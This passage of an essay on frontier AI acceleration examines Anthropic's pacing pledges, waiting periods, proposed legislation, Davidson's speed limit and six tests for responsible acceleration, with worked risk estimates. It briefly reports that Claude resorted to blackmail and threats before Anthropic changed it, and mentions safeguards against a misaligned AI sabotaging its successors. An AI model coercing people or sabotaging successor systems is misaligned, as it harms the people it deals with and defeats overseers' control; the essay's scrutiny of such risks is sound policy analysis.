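She was right about what the essay asked for. Anthropic must also have trained Opus 5.5 mostly or entirely before the essay appeared, so its release is weak evidence of whether the company was slowing down. Anthropic's decisions about models it had not yet trained are better evidence, and it did delay the next one. Still, according to Freedom Bunker, its share prospectus described a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier. A company probably couldn't follow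 such a schedule and slow down for long.

Anthropic's spending plans raise the same doubt. Calvin's complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* include the $500 billion of computing deals, a team designing Anthropic's own chips and heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and had begun before he called for pacing. Some of the computing power will also serve customers rather than train new models. But Anthropic has to pay for it, which will be harder if its rivals have better models to sell. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a similar commitment at xAI, which had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development while Musk was agreeing with Amodei.

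In October a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately asking Congress to pass. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden state rules on reporting risks and incidents. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic said two days after the full text appeared that it would change the language on state laws, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better.

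### What Amodei offered in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* asks for considerably more than the draft bill did. Amodei wants outside testing, embedded evaluators and the 60 to 90 day wait, which an agency could extend. He also wants the law to require risk assessments before labs train or use a new frontier model, and to ban labs from passing certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. States could add stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for negligence.

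He lists what Anthropic has already done without waiting for a law. It has delayed its next model and adopted its own 14-day wait, and it assesses risks before its more powerful training runs. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of engineers have moved to safety and security from the teams that train and run models, and that more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, are following. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model.

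Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is another promise of later restraint, and Anthropic alone would judge whether its condition had been met.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in December, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with much of the proposed law. He supported letting states go further and keeping companies liable for harm, and thought the United States was far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. But he disagreed with the strategy behind the law. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, so in Mowshowitz's view Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. The first does not justify the second if even the best practices are "woefully inadequate", as he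 believes. He also complained that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risks very small.

The whole plan depends on that assertion. Extra weeks for security and testing are very valuable if careful engineering is enough, but if alignment needs a discovery nobody has made, Anthropic could do everything on its list and still build something it can't control.

Others thought Amodei had asked for too little or too much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. OpenAI said in a post that day that it would rather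 never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but named no threshold, date or enforcer.

### Fourteen days or ninety

The gap between the wait Anthropic has adopted and the one it wants Congress to impose shows how much it will do alone. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85 after reading the second essay.

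To judge the offer, he assumes that once AI can improve itself, it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, within the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

But these totals assume that all capabilities research stops during each wait. Anthropic's rule only stops staff from using the newest model for this research, so they can continue with the previous one. Suppose each new model would make research twice as fast as the one before. Working without it for 14 days would then lose 7 days of progress, or 6 weeks over six generations. On the same assumption, the legal limit Amodei wants would add 6 to 9 months, still short of a year. The benefit is larger if new models speed up research by more than this, which is also when a delay is most needed.

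An evaluator inside Anthropic could check whether the company observed the wait, which is an advantage over most of its other measures. Somebody would have to log which jobs used the new model and decide which counted as safety work. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the essay doesn't say anyone will do this during the 14 days.

### What the limits cost

Some of these limits required no sacrifice. OpenAI never had to apply its Charter clause, and Anthropic gave up nothing under its pledge to pause before dropping it. The test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet took up about a week.

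Anthropic may have given up the most with its earliest act of restraint, when it kept the first Claude for research in 2022 and left the market open to ChatGPT. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Amodei's own account of several sacrifices the company made in 2026. Its filters for biological weapons block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own looser rules. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even if they buy through other countries. Between February and June it offered its Mythos-class models only to selected partners, so that they could repair their defences before such models became widely available. An unauthorised group still gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

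Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department put the most at risk. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* that being labelled a supply-chain risk could devastate the company's finances. Amodei made matters worse with a leaked memo that called Trump a petty dictator. He apologised for the memo but did not give up the two restrictions. A judge blocked the government's measures on 26 March (Mowshowitz, *AI #162*), so the company lost less than it had reason to fear.

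It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying six weeks. If a lead is typically three months, six weeks is half of it, and Amodei may fairly call that substantial. Critics suspect that the company missed its schedule and presented the delay as a sacrifice, since nobody outside had seen the original November date. But Anthropic had already told investors in an October prospectus, where false statements carry legal penalties, that it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect its models from theft. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay was published, according to WPXI, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

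Most of the limits that required a sacrifice from the labs restrict who may use a model, what they may use it for, or when the public gets it. Such limits can prevent a lot of harm without slowing the development of the next model. Anthropic could still use Mythos in its own research while withholding it from the public. By the company's count, the share of AI development work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The limits that directly concern acceleration are OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's interrupted training in August, its 14-day rule and the delay of its next model. Where these limits have a duration, they last weeks, and the lab that set each one also decides when to lift it.

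Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this is far too little for people with such beliefs (So8res, 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*). He doesn't claim to know whether a careful company may build superintelligence to keep it from careless ones. But he argues that a company that does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. When a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei's second essay, published eleven days after Soares's criticism, does ask for a law that would change the circumstances Soares describes. In January Anthropic will have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training again, probably before Congress has voted on anything.

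## What separates responsible from irresponsible acceleration?

If Anthropic starts training again in January, outsiders will want some way to tell whether it was right to. The arguments for and against acceleration suggest six tests that an organisation should pass before it knowingly brings a danger closer:

- No slower route would lead to the same protection.
- The work speeds up protection by more than it speeds up the danger.
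- The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by a wide margin.
- People with nothing to gain from the answer have checked it.
- The organisation has said in advance what would make it stop.
- It admits that it is accelerating the danger, and says roughly by how much.

Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher who proposed the tenfold margin, explains in *Principles for the AGI Race* why such rules are useful. Someone who simply picks the action with the best expected results will go wrong if their beliefs about the world are wrong, or if money and colleagues have distorted their judgement. Saunders wanted rules that would limit the damage even when the person following them is biased, misinformed or deliberately manipulated.

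### Looking for a slower route

An organisation that never looks for slower alternatives may expose people to danger for a benefit they could have had without it. To check for such alternatives, it can list them, estimate how much protection each would provide and how soon, and ask people who favour them to correct the list.

Saunders suggests several alternatives to racing. One is negotiation, which takes fewer resources than a race, and a country or company that never tries it is certain not to reach an agreement. The United States was able to build the atomic bomb partly because many of the best physicists preferred living there to living in Germany, and he wonders whether attracting them would have been enough, without building the bomb. AI developers could also compete on safety and reliability instead of capability. He also mentions sabotage, such as the wartime attacks on heavy water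 production in Norway, but would leave it to governments and doesn't recommend it today.

The easiest way to fake this test is to compare the project only with doing nothing, or with a worldwide ban that nobody expects. A lab can also describe the protection so narrowly that only its own project could provide it. For example, a lab has to build its next model if the aim is to understand that model's failures, but the models it already has may be enough if the aim is to understand how AI systems deceive people.

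### Protection before danger

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban is completely effective. For some technologies, such as destructive self-replicating machines, a single breach could be fatal. But people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons. A lab that builds frontier models and also funds safety research speeds up the protective technology but doesn't slow down the dangerous one.

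*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses clean energy to show how timing can reduce a harm. It distinguishes defensive, safety and substitute technologies. For AI, a defensive technology might be software that repairs security holes before a hostile system finds them, and a safety technology might be a better alignment method. A substitute might be a narrow medical system that finds cures without the general abilities that make AI dangerous. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), recommends differential technology development to governments, charitable funders and companies. The approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. A frontier lab has plenty of control over when it trains a model but is much less able to foresee the model's capabilities.

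Some technologies serve both attack and defence. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which protects a country's cities but may also make that country more willing to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who keeps it for their own side. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, partly because it might help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen wonders how far people's views of what is protective depend on which danger worries them. Bostrom also wrote that work which helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, but may be an advantage when "countries we identify as responsible" do it, a description that most countries and most AI labs would apply to themselves.

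Alignment research is a difficult case. One critic of practical alignment work compares it to making nuclear bombs reliable, because nobody would build bombs that went off at random. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that much of this work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. An alignment method protects people only from models whose developers use it. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. One test of whether work is protective is therefore whether it would still help if a criminal used another developer's model. Fixing a security hole would still help in that case, while training Claude to behave well mostly wouldn't.

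A safety-focused organisation can also ask whether customers would pay for its work. In his 2024 notes, Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers suffer an obvious and immediate harm. For example, after three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. He argues that markets supply safety badly when the harm is slow, is hard to measure or falls on other people. If he is right, companies will probably develop the safety features that customers want whether or not a safety-focused organisation does. Work that nobody would buy is more likely to add protection and less likely to attract investment in more capable models.

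A lab can appear to pass the test by relabelling ordinary research as safety work. In a rough research note, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) suggests that once AI is greatly speeding up research, a lab should use at least twice as much computing power to run AI on alignment as on improving capabilities. He admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary and that the two kinds of work may be hard to separate. An auditor could at least randomly sample jobs labelled as alignment and ask whether a team with no interest in safety would have run them anyway.

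### Room for error, and people who look for errors

In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused many deaths, though the number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers were experts in a field with well-tested equations, yet they were wrong by a factor of 2.5. A tenfold margin would cover an error of that size.

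An organisation can check its margin by repeating the calculation with pessimistic values and seeing whether the project still does more good than harm. The usual way to fake a margin is to leave out harms because nobody can measure them, while counting benefits that are just as hard to measure. For example, a lab might leave out its effect on its rivals' speed but count its influence on their safety practices.

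Saunders ranks the evidence of safety a developer might offer. Mathematical proof would be best, but nobody can specify the risks of AI precisely enough to prove anything about them. A solid theory of the technology would be second best. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations showed beyond reasonable doubt that it wouldn't. Saunders thinks he could have accepted a test on evidence that strong, but that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the world would probably have been too high. He doubts AI will ever have a theory as good. The best realistic evidence is an argument for safety that most of the relevant scientists accept, plus thorough testing.

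A developer ranks much lower if it finds dangerous behaviour and trains the model out of that particular behaviour without understanding its cause. Saunders considers this unacceptably risky where a catastrophe is possible, because the developer can't know how many similar faults remain. Claude stopped resorting to blackmail after Anthropic made changes, but by this standard that is strong evidence only if Anthropic understood why Claude had made threats.

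Outside checks matter because organisations rarely find errors they would prefer not to find. In 2002 Bostrom objected that reviews of potentially hazardous physics experiments often relied on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake, and suggested that a public watchdog commission the reviews. Saunders adds that people who have spent years making a system safe are badly placed to judge its risks. Davidson wants a responsible third party to approve a lab's most important decisions, including any decision to improve its AI rapidly.

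A lab can fake an outside check by choosing friendly reviewers, giving them only a few days or asking them a narrow question. It can also silence critics. When Saunders left OpenAI, the company threatened in its agreements to take shares worth millions of dollars from departing employees who criticised it. He points out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of its own safety group and used such an agreement to stop that person from telling the public or the government. The company began to undo these terms only after they became public. A real check therefore requires reviewers who can publish without permission and say what the company refused to show them.

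### A stopping point, and Davidson's speed limit

Saunders defines a developer as racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad in order to win, because it believes the world is better off if it wins. A lab that would prefer slower progress for everyone but carries on anyway is racing in this sense, even if it has no effect on its rivals' speed. Such a lab should write down what would make it leave the race, such as a comfortable lead or a rival that has become more responsible. It should also keep checking that the race is as close as it believes. A competitor that has stayed close by copying the leader may be unable to overtake if the leader slows down. Like Irving, Saunders thinks a lab could stop racing by moving its staff to other work, such as making existing models more reliable.

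An outsider could recognise a good stopping point from the written promise alone. A lab can fake one by choosing a condition that will never occur, or by reserving the right to interpret or replace it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

Davidson's proposal is more precise because it depends on a measurable rate. He is most worried about AI that makes a lab's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halved every 12 months in those years, it would halve every four months at the faster rate, falling to an eighth within a year. To leave some warning time, he wants labs to stop when the pace has doubled, measured as three years' worth of progress in 18 months, unless they already have strong protections. These include outside oversight, security good enough to keep out a foreign state, and safeguards against a misaligned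 AI sabotaging its successors.

By late 2026, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed looked a lot like this warning sign. The estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic had reached Davidson's trigger, because METR compared the company's pace with the year before instead of with 2020–23, and its range was wide. But it suggests that a lab that had adopted his rule would have needed to stop or show that its protections were ready.

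One of those protections is a speed limit. The lab works out how fast its capabilities could grow while its safety procedures still keep up, and promises not to go faster. Outside reviewers need time to examine each new system, and whistleblowers need time to speak up. If a review takes two months, a lab can't safely produce a new generation every month. The limit also reassures rivals. At present they can estimate a lab's pace from roughly how many chips it has, but they couldn't if better software alone produced very rapid progress, and they might then rush for fear of falling behind.

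Davidson allows a lab to exceed the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor", or to raise the limit by publishing a new policy.

Suppose a lab is three months ahead and its limit holds it to its usual pace. If a reckless rival doubles its pace, it gains a month on the lab every month, and the limit lasts only three months. If the rival speeds up by 20%, the limit lasts 15 months. Against a reckless rival, the speed limit is therefore a promise to hold back only until the lead is gone, much like Anthropic's 2026 promise to hold back only when it is well ahead. Davidson's version is stricter in one way, because a lab can't use the exception against a rival that is equally careful.

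Whether the exception defeats the rule depends mostly on who decides that a rival is less cautious. Most labs already believe their competitors are less cautious. If each lab may act on its own opinion, two careful labs can each declare the other less cautious, and both limits disappear. The rule can survive if an outside body has to agree and the exception ends as soon as the rival accepts the same limit. The right to publish a higher limit is more dangerous, since a lab can use it even without a rival. Requiring several months' notice would help by preventing a lab from raising its limit in the middle of a race.

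A legal limit avoids much of this difficulty, at least within one country, because it slows the reckless rival too. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* models a technology race in which penalties slow unsafe developers. The penalties generally reduced unsafe behaviour even when they weren't very efficient. Highly efficient penalties could do harm by holding back innovation, but only where the risk of disaster was low compared with what developers gained from speed. AI isn't such a case if the risk is anywhere near the figures some lab employees give.

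### Admitting the acceleration

People who bear a risk can't object to it, or correct the estimate, if nobody tells them about it. Putting a number on the estimate makes it easier to dispute. For example, a reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of investment, which allowed Christiano to dispute how much of that sum was due to ChatGPT.

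Companies can easily fake this openness with general warnings. An executive can say that AI is dangerous, or even that his company speeds up the field, without estimating the effect of any particular release. One check is to compare what a company tells the public about its pace with what it tells investors.

Openness can also speed up rivals. Hobbhahn and Räuker point out that a method shared only with careful developers may still leak. They note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to keep its results private by default for fear of accelerating AI. An organisation with this concern can publish its estimate of the acceleration without the method behind it. If even the estimate would reveal too much, it can show its work to an independent evaluator first and publish later.

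### Three cases

Suppose a lab's safety researchers find a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. The method would also make the models easier to sell, and the extra investment would bring the danger a month closer, adding 0.2 points to the risk. There is an even chance that somebody else would have found the method later but still in time to use it, so the expected benefit is only 0.25 points, or 1.25 times the harm. The method would pass a test that requires the benefit to exceed the harm, but fail one that requires the benefit to be ten times the harm.

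This calculation doesn't halve the harm, because the investment arrives early even if somebody else would have found the method later. A lab could argue that the investment was also coming anyway. The table shows how much the result depends on what the lab counts as replaceable, assuming an even chance of replacement in each case.

| What might have come anyway | Harm (points) | Benefit (points) | Benefit divided by harm |
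|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the investment nor the protection | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Only the protection | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Only the investment | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

A lab that wants to go ahead will be tempted to call the harm replaceable and count the whole benefit as its own. Even then, the benefit would be less than ten times the harm. With a benefit of 0.25 points, reaching that ratio would require the harm to fall to 0.025 points, which is less than four days of acceleration. The lab might get closer by using the method only on research models until it has models dangerous enough to need it. This would provide nearly the same protection more slowly, although the lab would learn less about how the method works in everyday use.

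A nonprofit evaluator might write a harder test of whether AI can do AI research because the old tests have become too easy to give any warning. But labs may train their models on similar tasks, and so improve the ability the test was meant to detect. A high score would also show rivals what is possible. Hobbhahn and Räuker think that accelerating AI just to try out safety techniques on stronger models is already rather dangerous, and compare it to gain-of-function research. Writing a test is much less dangerous than building a stronger model, but it needs some of the same care.

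The evaluator can reduce the acceleration by keeping the tasks secret and publishing only the results. The response to a high score matters even more. Davidson describes a test of ten AI research tasks, where a lab could argue that a model that can't do five of them by itself won't speed up research very much. The lab would intend to pause if a model passed. This gives the lab a reason to want a low score rather than train for a high one, as it might for a public ranking. It might then test the model carelessly, so the evaluator should run the test itself and give the model the best available tools. An evaluation with secret tasks and an agreed response could pass all six tests. A public ranking that nobody has promised to act on probably fails, unless the scores alarm people enough that they respond anyway.

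The hardest case to defend is a lab that trains a stronger model three months before its rivals would. If the rivals hurry to match it and the whole field ends up three months ahead, the harm is 0.6 percentage points of added risk, at 0.2 points a month. The lab would have to reduce risk by more than 0.6 points to produce any net benefit. For a benefit ten times the harm, it would have to reduce risk by 6 points with one model, which is more than half of the total if the total risk were 10%.

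A lab that trains a model early might provide protection without bringing the danger much closer if it gives the model first to people who repair security holes and to outside safety researchers, and keeps it out of capabilities research. It would also have to let its rivals catch up before training the next model. But it would then lose its lead, which is usually the reason for training early. A lab that intends to use the new model to build the next one sooner fails the test of protection before danger, unless it can show that safety research will speed up even more.

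### Too strict, or impossible to pass

Some people think that no frontier developer could pass these tests, whatever its intentions. The best kinds of evidence in Saunders's ranking don't exist for AI, and nobody with enough knowledge to check a lab's case is wholly independent of the industry. One reader of his essay suspected that anyone able to raise the money for a frontier lab is unlikely to want to follow such rules. If no frontier developer can pass, frontier labs shouldn't be accelerating at all, and lowering the tests until one passes would hide that. A lab might also pass only the two easiest tests, by publishing a frank essay with some conditions for stopping, and receive credit for the other four.

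Others object that the tests are too strict. In the first case, the method reduced the risk by 0.05 percentage points on balance. With eight billion people alive, that would save an expected four million lives, and a lab that insists on a tenfold margin would forgo saving them. Hobbhahn and Räuker found no single policy on acceleration clearly best, but thought that careful groups may sometimes have to accelerate because careless ones are advancing the field anyway. Forgoing those four million lives would be a serious loss, but the figure depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If a lost month adds 0.3 points to the risk instead of 0.2, the same method causes an expected four million deaths on balance.

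The tests can be less strict when less is at stake. A researcher whose paper might bring the danger a few hours closer doesn't need an outside audit, although a funder that supports hundreds of such papers should estimate their total effect. The full set of tests is for decisions such as training a new frontier model, where one organisation can do a great deal of harm that may be impossible to undo.

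Saunders also considered what employees should do if their company fails. He wrote in his essay that the safest default was to leave, and he eventually left OpenAI himself. In a later comment, though, he said he didn't blame people who thought it through and stayed because they had no real way to change anything. But he wanted them to remember what was wrong and look for ways to improve it. For instance, they might decide in advance what chance of success a campaign for a pause would need before they would quit and support it.
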